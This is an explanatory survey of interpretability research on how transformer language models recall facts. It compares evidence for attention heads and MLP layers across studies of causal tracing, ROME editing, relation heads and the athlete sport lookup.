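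In the false answers examined, the circuit lacked an effective mover head, or the mover head selected the wrong information. In GPT-2 medium and large, many layers contributed gradually, while in TinyLlama the special heads were more concentrated.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Some heads help a model output a stored fact over a competing answer without writing the fact themselves. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. They used 10,000 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly when the prompt left out the false statement.

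GPT-2 small scored the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases. Direct logit attribution showed several heads in layers 9 and 10 raising "Google" relative to "Apple". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution favoring "Apple" over "Google".

Those two heads attended mainly to "Google" in the false statement and lowered its score, rather than reading "Apple" from the subject. An experimenter who measured only the difference between the two answers' scores could easily mistake them for heads that extract the stored fact. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier research had linked the same heads to suppressing copied tokens.

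Two interventions support this account. Ablating both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false attribute by five raised that share from about 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. Unlike attention knockout, multiplying the attention this way left the other attention weights unchanged. The researchers tried four multipliers and used the one that produced the most true answers.

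Suppressing "Google" could make the model output "Apple" only if other components had already given "Apple" a high score. The intervention therefore shows that these heads influence which answer the model gives, but not where the stored fact comes from.

### Reading the relation from separate heads

In Popovič and Färber's relation experiment, the probe (a trained classifier) was more accurate when it received each head's contribution separately than when it received the attention state without separate heads. Accuracy was 91.1% versus 86.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 89.7% versus 75.1% in Qwen3-4B.

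Heads therefore contribute different information about the relation, and adding their outputs makes some of it harder for a linear classifier to recover. Later layers receive only the sum, so the higher figure may overstate how much of this information they can use.

Popovič and Färber also calculated how much each head supported the probe's decision by multiplying the head's output by the probe's weights. The probe's precision on a relation varied with how widely this support was spread across heads. They point out that these scores explain the probe, not the model's computation.

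### Head roles change during training

A head's role can change after the model has learned a fact. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B across 40 training snapshots and the final model, using 160 facts from ten relations. For each token, they traced the prediction backwards through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They did not ablate any components, so the results show which ones contributed to a prediction but not which were necessary for it.

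A head counted as general if it contributed across whole sentences, and as answer-specific if it contributed only to the answers of particular facts. Other categories covered heads that contributed to subjects and answers, or to the answers of one relation. The number of active heads rose from 113 in the first snapshot to 423 in the final model. General heads increased from 94 to 233, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Nearly 60% of heads were still inactive on these 160 facts in the final model.

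General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Answer-specific heads had a 48% chance of keeping theirs and a 29% chance of becoming inactive. Hakimi and colleagues also measured the overlap between sets of heads by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The answer-specific heads in the last snapshot and those in the final model had an overlap of about 0.2, the same as two sets of 99 heads that share 33.

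That low overlap partly reflects the long gap in training between the last snapshot, taken after about 838 billion tokens, and the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion. But heads also changed roles between closely spaced snapshots, after the model had learned to answer most of the location questions. Evidently, different heads can contribute to the same facts at different points in training.

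The MLP layers looked more stable than the attention heads, but Hakimi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this contrast. They treated each MLP layer as one unit, although it contains thousands of neurons, and used a much higher threshold for MLP layers than for heads, so they could have missed changes in what individual neurons do. The contrast is therefore limited evidence that MLP layers hold the facts while attention changes around them.

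### Heads that relay what a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of specialized copying. Gurnee and colleagues searched the residual stream of Claude models for directions that represent concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each vocabulary token, they found the direction that, averaged over many texts, most raises the chance of the model producing that token now or later.

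The researchers then searched the value-output matrices for heads that relay these directions between positions. A head scored well if it amplified these directions more than random ones and if its output for each direction resembled that direction more than any of the others. The second requirement is close to the definition of copying. They selected the top 1% of heads in the layers where the directions carried coherent content.

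Ablating the selected relay heads changed the concepts available at later positions. At the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest concepts remained, compared with 86% after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so the relay heads would look almost redundant if judged by ordinary text prediction.

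The result was very different in another task, where the researchers inserted a concept into the model's residual stream and measured how often the model reported it. Ablating the relay heads cut this rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads did not reduce it.

These heads may contribute little to recalling who owns Beats Music. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the model doesn't rely on these reportable representations to recall simple facts. The relay heads are good evidence that some attention heads copy information, but they don't show that subject heads work the same way.

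Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested how such information reaches the position where a model must use it. In one task, Qwen3.6-27B received a passage and a table matching languages to symbols, and had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri patched in activations from a run with a passage in another language, then measured how far that language rose among the concepts the model could report.

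Patching the attention output in layer 39 had 85% of the effect of patching the whole residual stream there, while patching the MLP output had the opposite effect. When the question didn't require the language, the effect of patching attention was about a sixteenth as large. Mazaheri cautions that separate patching effects needn't add up, so the 85% isn't an exact measure of attention's contribution.

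One head in that layer matched the effect of the whole attention output on the language task. On a second task, which required the model to track objects that swapped places, no head dominated. A head that Mazaheri chose in advance had about a fifth of the residual stream's effect, and attention in layer 48 mattered about as much as attention in layer 39.

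## Do MLP layers supply the facts, and in every model?

If an attention head moves "Apple" from the position of "Music" to the end of the prompt, an earlier part of the model must have put "Apple" at the position of "Music". The early MLP layers are the obvious candidate, since zeroing them at the subject's last token removed most of the related words from that token's vector. Other researchers have looked for facts in the MLP weights, and some have rewritten a fact by editing a single MLP layer. Their evidence is good for GPT-style models but less clear for the Qwen family, where early attention layers seem to matter more.

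### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers work like lookup tables comes largely from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats each row of an MLP layer's second matrix, W₂, as a value, and the matching column of W₁ as its key. The better the incoming vector matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream. This description fits any MLP layer, even one with random weights, so evidence of stored knowledge has to come from what the keys respond to and what the values promote.

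The researchers examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 10 keys per layer, found the 25 training fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in those fragments. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording. One key responded to fragments that ended in "substitutes". In higher layers, the patterns more often concerned meaning. One key there responded to texts about TV shows.

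The researchers projected each value onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that followed the fragment that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but they matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. Random guessing would be right about 0.0004% of the time, because the vocabulary had about 270,000 tokens.

A single value rarely determined a layer's output. A typical text activated 10 to 50% of a layer's keys. For at least 68% of texts, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values. A layer could therefore promote "Apple" through a sum of hundreds of values, even if none of them ranked "Apple" first.

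Researchers still interpret MLP layers this way. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the MLP layer. But the patterns the students found were mostly word sequences and topics. They show that MLP layers link kinds of text to likely next words, not that the layers store facts such as who owns Beats Music.

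### Tracing a fact through the model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts about particular subjects using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one vector, or the output of one kind of component, to its value from the clean run. They then calculate

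indirect effect = P(Seattle after restoring) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run)

For example, if the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.45, that vector has an indirect effect of 0.40.

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt, where extraction takes place.

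A restored vector could help because it already contains "Seattle", or because later MLP layers use it to produce "Seattle". To separate these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored the vector but fixed the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run, a method they call severing. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention produced no similar gap. The low-layer vectors therefore seem to help only if the middle MLP layers can process them.

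Meng and colleagues conclude that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorized properties to it, and that attention later copies these properties to the last position. The severing results fit this account well, but like the enrichment results, they would also fit a model whose middle MLP layers only prepare the name for a later component that produces "Seattle".

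### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could write a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, into a single MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the layer's second matrix, W₂.

They first find a key k for the subject. This is the list of numbers that W₂ receives at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. Next, they search for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. Finally, they change the matrix so that k produces v. With vectors written as rows, the new matrix is

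W₂ + C⁻¹kᵀ · (v − k·W₂) / (k·C⁻¹·kᵀ)

Here kᵀ is k written as a column, and the matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying k by the new matrix gives exactly v.

An edit can spread to other subjects. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that C⁻¹ has no effect, and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0). A subject whose key is (0, 1) produces the same output as before. But a subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, and the model may place it in Paris too. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces this problem by making the change smaller for keys that are common in ordinary text.

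The table gives results for 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues created for this purpose. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third shows how often it still preferred the old answer for similar subjects, where that answer was true.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
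|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he often worked with "a fellow physician". The edit did not move Robert Millikan, another physicist, into medicine. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. By contrast, edits to attention in the later layers led the model to repeat the new answer without applying it more generally.

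An edit works in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change the model's output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that output requires a separate edit.

These results show that one MLP layer can hold a fact about a subject in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that "Seattle" was in that layer before the edit. ROME works without locating the old fact, because v only needs to outweigh it, wherever it comes from.

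### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If causal tracing finds the layers that store a fact, those layers should be the best ones to edit. Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results roughly agreed when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Researchers usually edit this model somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers outside that range.

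Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit with

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75, because it achieves three quarters of the possible increase.

At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

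Those two figures left very little variation for tracing to explain. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from poor edits at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

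Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one could override what several others contribute. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising, because later layers normally depend on the right input from earlier ones, and they leave it for others to test.

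Meng and colleagues had already made a similar suggestion, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should work at any middle layer, whichever layer held the original fact. But ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, well outside the range this conjecture covers.

Causal tracing may still have found the right token position. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as tracing would predict, although nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts.

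This objection weakens the argument from editing more than the argument from tracing. If edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little sign of a fact, their success at layer 6 can't confirm that the fact was there. The objection doesn't make attention a more likely source of the facts, though, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers.

### How one model looks up an athlete's sport

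A better test of whether MLP layers supply a fact is to remove attention from the layers where the lookup happens and see if the fact still appears. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2023 with Pythia-2.8B, the main model in Chughtai and colleagues' study of subject heads. Their prompts covered 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and each began with the fact that Tiger Woods plays golf, which made it clear that the answer should be a sport.

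The team included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Without this threshold, a model that guessed the sport of 1,000 unknown athletes would get about 333 right by luck, and these would look like recalled facts. The threshold makes such lucky guesses less likely to be included but doesn't rule them out.

They found that the model recalls the sport in roughly three stages:

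- Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the earlier parts of the name to the position of its last token.
- MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport.
- A few attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

To test the copying stage, they built a classifier from that head's value-output matrix and the unembedding vectors for the three sports. It gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes when applied to the last token of the name at layer 16, and was already right for about 90% by layer 6.

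They then tested the lookup on its own by giving the model only the athlete's name and replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. The classifier was still right 85% of the time after layer 6, and up to 94% of the time when they included more MLP layers. Accuracy collapsed when they removed attention in layer 0 or layer 1.

For two-token names, the team simplified the model further by replacing the early layers with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. They then passed this sum through the five original MLP layers. In a later post, Google DeepMind reports 86% accuracy for this version on a filtered set of names. The team did not retrain the MLP layers, so the link between names and sports must have come from Pythia's own weights.

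Adding up the parts of a name can't identify athletes reliably. Suppose "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan" each add a fixed amount to the score for basketball, and the model counts anyone above a threshold as a basketball player. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are both above the threshold, their scores add up to more than twice the threshold. The scores for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same total, so the model must count at least one of them as a basketball player too.

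An MLP layer avoids this problem because its non-linear function σ can respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together without responding to either one alone. A value-output matrix is linear, so it can't do this with a plain sum of names. Attention could still store facts, since attention weights are not linear and a head may also read a vector that earlier MLP layers have changed.

Chughtai and colleagues found that head 9 in layer 21 writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan, but their test didn't show whether the sport was already in the vector the head read. The athlete study helps answer this. The DeepMind team traced that head's input and found that much of its effect came from what head 20 in layer 16 had written at the last token of the name. Head 20 in turn depended mostly on earlier MLP outputs at that position.

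There is also evidence that the vector at the end of the name contains the sport and not just the athlete's identity. The team trained linear classifiers on 80% of the names, and by layer 6 these classifiers did well on the other 20%. They had never seen the test athletes, so they must have used something that players of the same sport have in common. An attention head could use the same signal to copy the sport without storing anything about individual athletes.

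The team says it mostly failed to work out how the five MLP layers perform the lookup, but it found one neuron in layer 5 that was usually more active for baseball players. Replacing that neuron's output with its average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the neuron helped but was far from the only source of the answer. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, different facts mostly depended on different neurons.

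This is the strongest evidence here that MLP layers store facts, but it covers one model and one attribute with only three possible values. The team suspects that models recall other kinds of facts in a similar way, though it didn't test this.

### Restoring old MLP weights

Nguyen and colleagues' weight swap, which combined old MLP weights with new attention weights, restored some recall of bit strings that their models had forgotten during 40,000 steps of training on new ones. They claim above-chance accuracy, not full recovery. Some loss is likely even if the MLP layers had stored every string, because the old MLP weights had adapted to attention outputs that later changed. But the old attention weights might also have held some of the missing information. The opposite hybrid, with old attention weights and new MLP weights, could have tested this, since any recall of the old strings would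 have to come from attention. Nguyen and colleagues don't report that test.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that MLP layers can store new information. At regular points during training, they copied a model, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its MLP weights on strings it had never seen. The copies learned to predict many of the new bits, and copies from later in training generally did better. Since only the MLP weights could change, they must have stored what the copies learned about these strings. For the same reason, the result doesn't show where an unrestricted model would store new information.

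Attention was still essential because it supplied the MLP with the information needed to identify the string the model was reading. A linear classifier could recognize 1,000 new strings from the attention outputs with over 80% accuracy from early in training, but its accuracy stayed below 50% when it used the MLP outputs. Models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the strings at all.

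The division of labour is fairly clear in these models, but the data are random bits rather than language. The models in these tests also have only one layer, so no later attention layer could extract an attribute from the MLP's output.

### Do Qwen models store facts in attention?

The tracing, editing and athlete studies all used GPT-2, GPT-J or Pythia, which are fairly old models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, by Choe, Cho and colleagues, covers 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, the researchers took 100 facts it completed correctly and ran three tests at the subject's last token.

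The first test was restoration, as in causal tracing. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect, which matches what Meng and colleagues found. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLP layers in those models.

In the second test, called severing, the researchers restored the subject's vector but held either attention or MLP outputs at their corrupted values in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored vector's effect disappeared.

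| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, and Qwen looks much like LLaMA. This conflicts with the restoration results.

The third test was a knockout similar to the one Geva and colleagues used in 2023 to study subject enrichment. The researchers zeroed the attention or MLP updates in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, this number fell sharply when they zeroed early MLP updates. In the two Qwen-based models in the table, it also fell sharply when they zeroed early attention updates.

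Choe and colleagues trust the knockout test more than the severing test. They argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer, so severing underestimates what attention does. On this basis, they say Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers.

All three results would also make sense if early attention only assembled the subject's name. In the restoration test, noise covers both "Beats" and "Music". Restoring the attention output at "Music" brings back clean information about "Beats", and later MLP layers could then look up "Apple", so attention would have a large effect even if it stored no facts. In the knockout test, zeroing attention would keep "Beats" from reaching "Music", so the model would no longer represent which company the text is about.

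On this reading, severing attention should do little damage. The experimenters restore only the vector at "Music" and leave "Beats" noisy, so later attention layers can bring in only a noisy version of "Beats", whether or not they are severed. The MLP layers can still use the restored vector, so severing them should do much more damage, and it did.

The severing results count against the idea that attention heads read the restored vector at "Music" and produce "Apple" from it, since cutting off such heads should have removed much of the effect. But the test could miss a head that produces "Apple" after reading "Beats", because "Beats" was noisy throughout. Attention could therefore still store facts in other ways.

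Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, to check whether long names could explain the pattern. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek relative than in the GPT models. A single-token subject has no earlier parts for attention to collect, so assembling names can't be the whole explanation.

Even this result doesn't show that attention stores the facts. An early head might read the subject's own position and write a second copy of its identity. Restoring the clean copy in the noisy run would then help later MLP layers find the right fact. Severing or knockout results for single-token subjects would help test this, but the researchers don't report any. It would also help to know whether a linear classifier could read the attributes of subjects it wasn't trained on from Qwen's early attention outputs,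 or only after the next few MLP layers.

The DeepSeek results don't add an independent family, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a Qwen model further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The distilled models mostly resembled the models they came from, and the one based on LLaMA relied on early MLP layers, as most LLaMA models did. All the Qwen models in the study were from the 2.5 generation.

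Results also varied within model families. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also had a strong restoration effect, and LLaMA-3.2-3B lost many related words when the researchers knocked out early attention. The 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model depended on both early attention and early MLP layers, while the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues found that neither MLP width, number of heads, attention type nor vocabulary size consistently predicted which models would depend on early attention.

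## Do attention heads hold facts in their own weights?

Geva and colleagues provide much of the evidence that attention moves attributes, but they also found many heads whose weights link a subject directly to its attribute. They concluded that attention parameters encode factual associations too.

### Reading a head's weights as a table

To turn a head's value-output matrix into a table that maps tokens to tokens, Geva and colleagues multiplied it on both sides by the matrix E, which has one row for each token's initial vector:

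G = E · Wᵥₒ · Eᵀ

The entry in row s and column t is the score the head would give token t if it attended only to the raw vector of token s. For each extraction event, the researchers checked the rows for the subject's tokens and counted a mapping if the attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in any of those rows.

One example is "iPod Classic", with the attribute "Apple". For head 3 in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens in the "iPod" row include "Macintosh", "iPod", "Mac", "Perse", "Apple" and "MacBook". "Apple" is in the top ten, so the mapping counts. But the row favours words associated with Apple products, along with some noise, rather than singling out the manufacturer.

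Geva and colleagues found such a head for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of prompts. Their strongest mappings covered hundreds of associations, such as "Blackhawks" to "Chicago" and "Japanese" to "Tokyo", so the researchers call these heads "knowledge hubs".

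Some of the mappings look more like guesses based on a name. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 links "van" to "Amsterdam", as it presumably would for anyone else with "van" in their name. One hub links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". These associations are in the head's weights, but they don't identify a particular person.

### What else could produce a match?

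Geva and colleagues give no chance baseline. A random row would have a given token in its top ten about 0.02% of the time (10 in 50,000), but the overall chance of a match depends on how many heads they searched for each event, which they don't specify. For a three-token subject, searching the 25 heads in one layer would produce a match by chance about 1.5% of the time. Searching all 1,200 heads would do so with probability

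1 − (1 − 0.0002)³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 51%

That is more than the 30.2% they found.

The mappings are concentrated in 150 heads, which is unlikely to be pure chance. GPT-2 XL had about 2,600 extraction events, so roughly 780 had a match. If each match had been equally likely to fall in any of the 1,200 heads, about 570 heads would have had at least one.

Common answers could still inflate the result. A head that puts "France" in the top ten for almost every token would match every subject whose attribute is "France". The researchers could have tested for this by pairing subjects with other subjects' attributes and counting the matches again.

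A head that only copies could also pass the test. On a prompt about who makes the Toyota Corolla, it would map "Toyota" to "Toyota". It could also pass when the subject's name doesn't contain the answer. If the value-output matrix left every vector unchanged, each row of G would rank tokens by their similarity to the subject token. "Apple" could easily be among the tokens most similar to "iPod", since initial token vectors already encode some attributes.

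The "iPod" row includes "iPod" itself, and the "van" row includes "van", as we would expect from partial copying. Running the test with a matrix that leaves vectors unchanged would show how many matches come from similarity alone. Geva and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Heads that map countries to capitals

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested whether heads encode whole relations. For each relation, they collected pairs of single-token words, such as "France" and "Paris", and gave every head a score:

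score = (pairs whose second word is in the top k of the first word's row) / (all pairs)

They set k to 10 for most relations in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and to 25 in Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. In GPT-2 XL, 250 heads implemented at least one tested relation. When they replaced the heads with random matrices of similar magnitude, only 5 of 1,200 passed in GPT-2 XL, and none in the other five models.

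The best head in GPT-2 XL put the right capital in its top ten for 42 of the 43 countries (98%). To test whether the model used such heads, the researchers zeroed their outputs at the last position, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They included heads below the 15% threshold but stopped if accuracy reached zero. The table compares the results with those from removing the same number of random heads.

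| Model and relation | Best head's score | Heads removed | Accuracy before and after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, country to capital | 98% | 38 | 88% → 0% | 86% |
| Pythia-12B, country to capital | 97% | 75 | 97% → 0% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country to capital | 49% | 19 | 89% → 22% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, country to capital | 87% | 118 | 84% → 29% | 85% |
| GPT-2 XL, product to company | 65% | 73 | 40% → 8% | 40% |
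| Llama-3.1-8B, product to company | 18% | 12 | 54% → 51% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, product to company | 36% | 59 | 67% → 64% | 67% |

The heads that map countries to capitals clearly matter for answering questions about capitals. In GPT-2 XL, removing them barely changed accuracy on a control task, from 71% to 72%. But removing heads that only move the capitals would do the same damage to answers about capitals.

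The results are weaker for the relation between products and companies, which is the one most like the Beats Music example. Removing the relevant heads hurt GPT-2 XL badly but barely affected either Llama model. Other heads or MLP layers may supply or move the answer in those models, or the method may miss the heads that do.

A head could also pass the 15% threshold without distinguishing between countries. A head that always promoted the same ten capitals would score 23% on GPT-2 XL's 43 countries. With k set to 25, a head that always promoted the same 25 capitals would score 56% on Llama's 45 countries, above the best score in Llama-3.1-8B. The best heads in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-70B score too high for this explanation.

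Part of the mapping might also come from an MLP layer. For every model except Llama-3.1-70B, Elhelo and Geva passed the token vectors through the model's first MLP layer before applying the head's matrix. That layer could have added information about Paris to the vector for "France". For Llama-3.1-70B, they used the raw token vectors, and the best head's top 25 still included 39 of the 45 capitals.

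The random matrices don't rule out copying, because they would destroy any similarity between "France" and "Paris" that a copying head could exploit. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) compares two heads in GPT-2 small that both move information about the country to the last position. Given only the country's token vector, the matrix of head 8 in layer 9 produces some capitals, but the matrix of head 0 in layer 10 lacks this mapping. Both heads use the same token vectors, so the mapping must depend on the head's own weights.

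*VISIT* (2023) shows that heads in GPT-2 can produce a capital together. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention layer raised the probability of "Tokyo" from less than 1% to 25%. The two largest head outputs in that layer represented Japanese concepts and cities. The vector that attention read from "Japan" already pointed towards "Tokyo" when projected onto the vocabulary, so the example doesn't show that these heads created the association.

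### How much can one head store?

GPT-2 XL represents each position with 1,600 numbers, and each of the 25 attention heads in a layer works with 64. A head's value matrix has 1,600 × 64 = 102,400 weights, and its output matrix has the same number, totaling 204,800. Their product has 2.56 million entries but a rank of at most 64, so the head can read its input along at most 64 independent directions.

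A standard decomposition makes this limit easier to see:

x · Wᵥₒ = Σₖ gₖ · (x · uₖ) · vₖ

The head measures how far x points in each reading direction uₖ, then writes the corresponding vₖ, scaled by that amount and by the strength gₖ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this decomposition on heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one materials-related head, separate directions correspond to "steel", "paper" and "glass". Such directions could hold separate associations or parts of a more general rule.

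Each pair of directions is comparable in size to one key and value in an MLP layer. The 25 heads in a GPT-2 XL layer together have up to 1,600 pairs of directions, while the MLP in the same layer has 6,400 key-value pairs. Ignoring biases, the weights of each block are divided as follows.

| Part of the block | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, choosing where to read | 5.12 million | one sixth |
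| Attention, value and output matrices | 5.12 million | one sixth |
| MLP layer | 20.48 million | two thirds |

Attention therefore has about a third of the weights, but only half of those, in the value and output matrices, determine what the heads write. Across all 48 layers, these matrices still have about 246 million weights, which leaves room for many facts.

### A general rule or a list of facts?

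Whether a country-to-capital head stores facts depends partly on how the model represents countries and capitals. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector identify the country, and the third is +1 for the country itself and −1 for its capital. France is (1, 0, 1), Paris is (1, 0, −1), Japan is (0, 1, 1) and Tokyo is (0, 1, −1). A head that keeps the first two coordinates and reverses the sign of the third turns France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo.

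This head applies the same rule to every country. The link between France and Paris is in their vectors, which share the coordinates (1, 0), so the head moves the attribute and converts it in the process.

Now suppose France is (1, 0, 0, 0), Japan is (0, 1, 0, 0), Paris is (0, 0, 1, 0) and Tokyo is (0, 0, 0, 1). Nothing in these vectors links France to Paris or Japan to Tokyo, so the head has to store both facts in its own weights. It needs one weight to map France to Paris and another to map Japan to Tokyo, and an experimenter could change either without affecting the other.

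A score of 98% doesn't distinguish between these cases. A rank-64 matrix could in principle store all 43 country-capital pairs separately, as long as no country's vector is a combination of the others. It couldn't store hundreds of unrelated mappings exactly, as the hubs would require, but the top-ten test allows for a lot of error.

Some hub mappings look more like the result of a general rule. One head maps "Illinois" to "Chicago", "Chicago" to "Illinois", and "Saskatchewan" to "Alberta". Another maps "Vietnamese" to "Thai". A head that preserved rough geographic information could produce all of these, including the mistakes. But similar errors could come from separately stored facts that interfere with each other.

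To find out how much the vectors already contain, an experimenter could fit a simple matrix that maps the raw vectors of some countries to those of their capitals, then test it on other countries. If it found their capitals, the vectors must already link countries to capitals in a regular way. Elhelo and Geva don't report this test, but they do report that scores from single-token countries predict how heads behave on countries with longer names. In GPT-2 XL, the scores' correlation with the heads' actual outputs was 0.97 for longer names when each head could attend only to the end of the name, and 0.98 for single-token names. This is consistent with the heads applying a general rule, but earlier layers may already have added the capitals of the countries with longer names.

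The method is less informative about facts such as who owns Beats Music, because neither "Beats" nor "Music" identifies the company on its own. A head might map the combined name to "Apple" without mapping either raw token to it. A head may therefore have stored the fact even where Geva and colleagues found no mapping.

### Editing attention weights

Another approach is to edit attention weights and see whether the model's answer changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this with PMET, a method for rewriting facts in GPT-J. Like ROME, PMET changes a weight matrix so that a subject's key produces a new output, but it can rewrite thousands of facts at once. It normally changes only MLP weights, because Li and colleagues think attention mainly encodes general patterns for extracting knowledge. In one experiment, they also edited the attention layers' output matrices.

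| Facts edited | New answer preferred after rewording: MLP only → both | Old answer kept for similar subjects: MLP only → both |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.1% → 96.8% | 80.1% → 78.9% |
| 5,623 | 94.5% → 96.0% | 74.2% → 70.8% |
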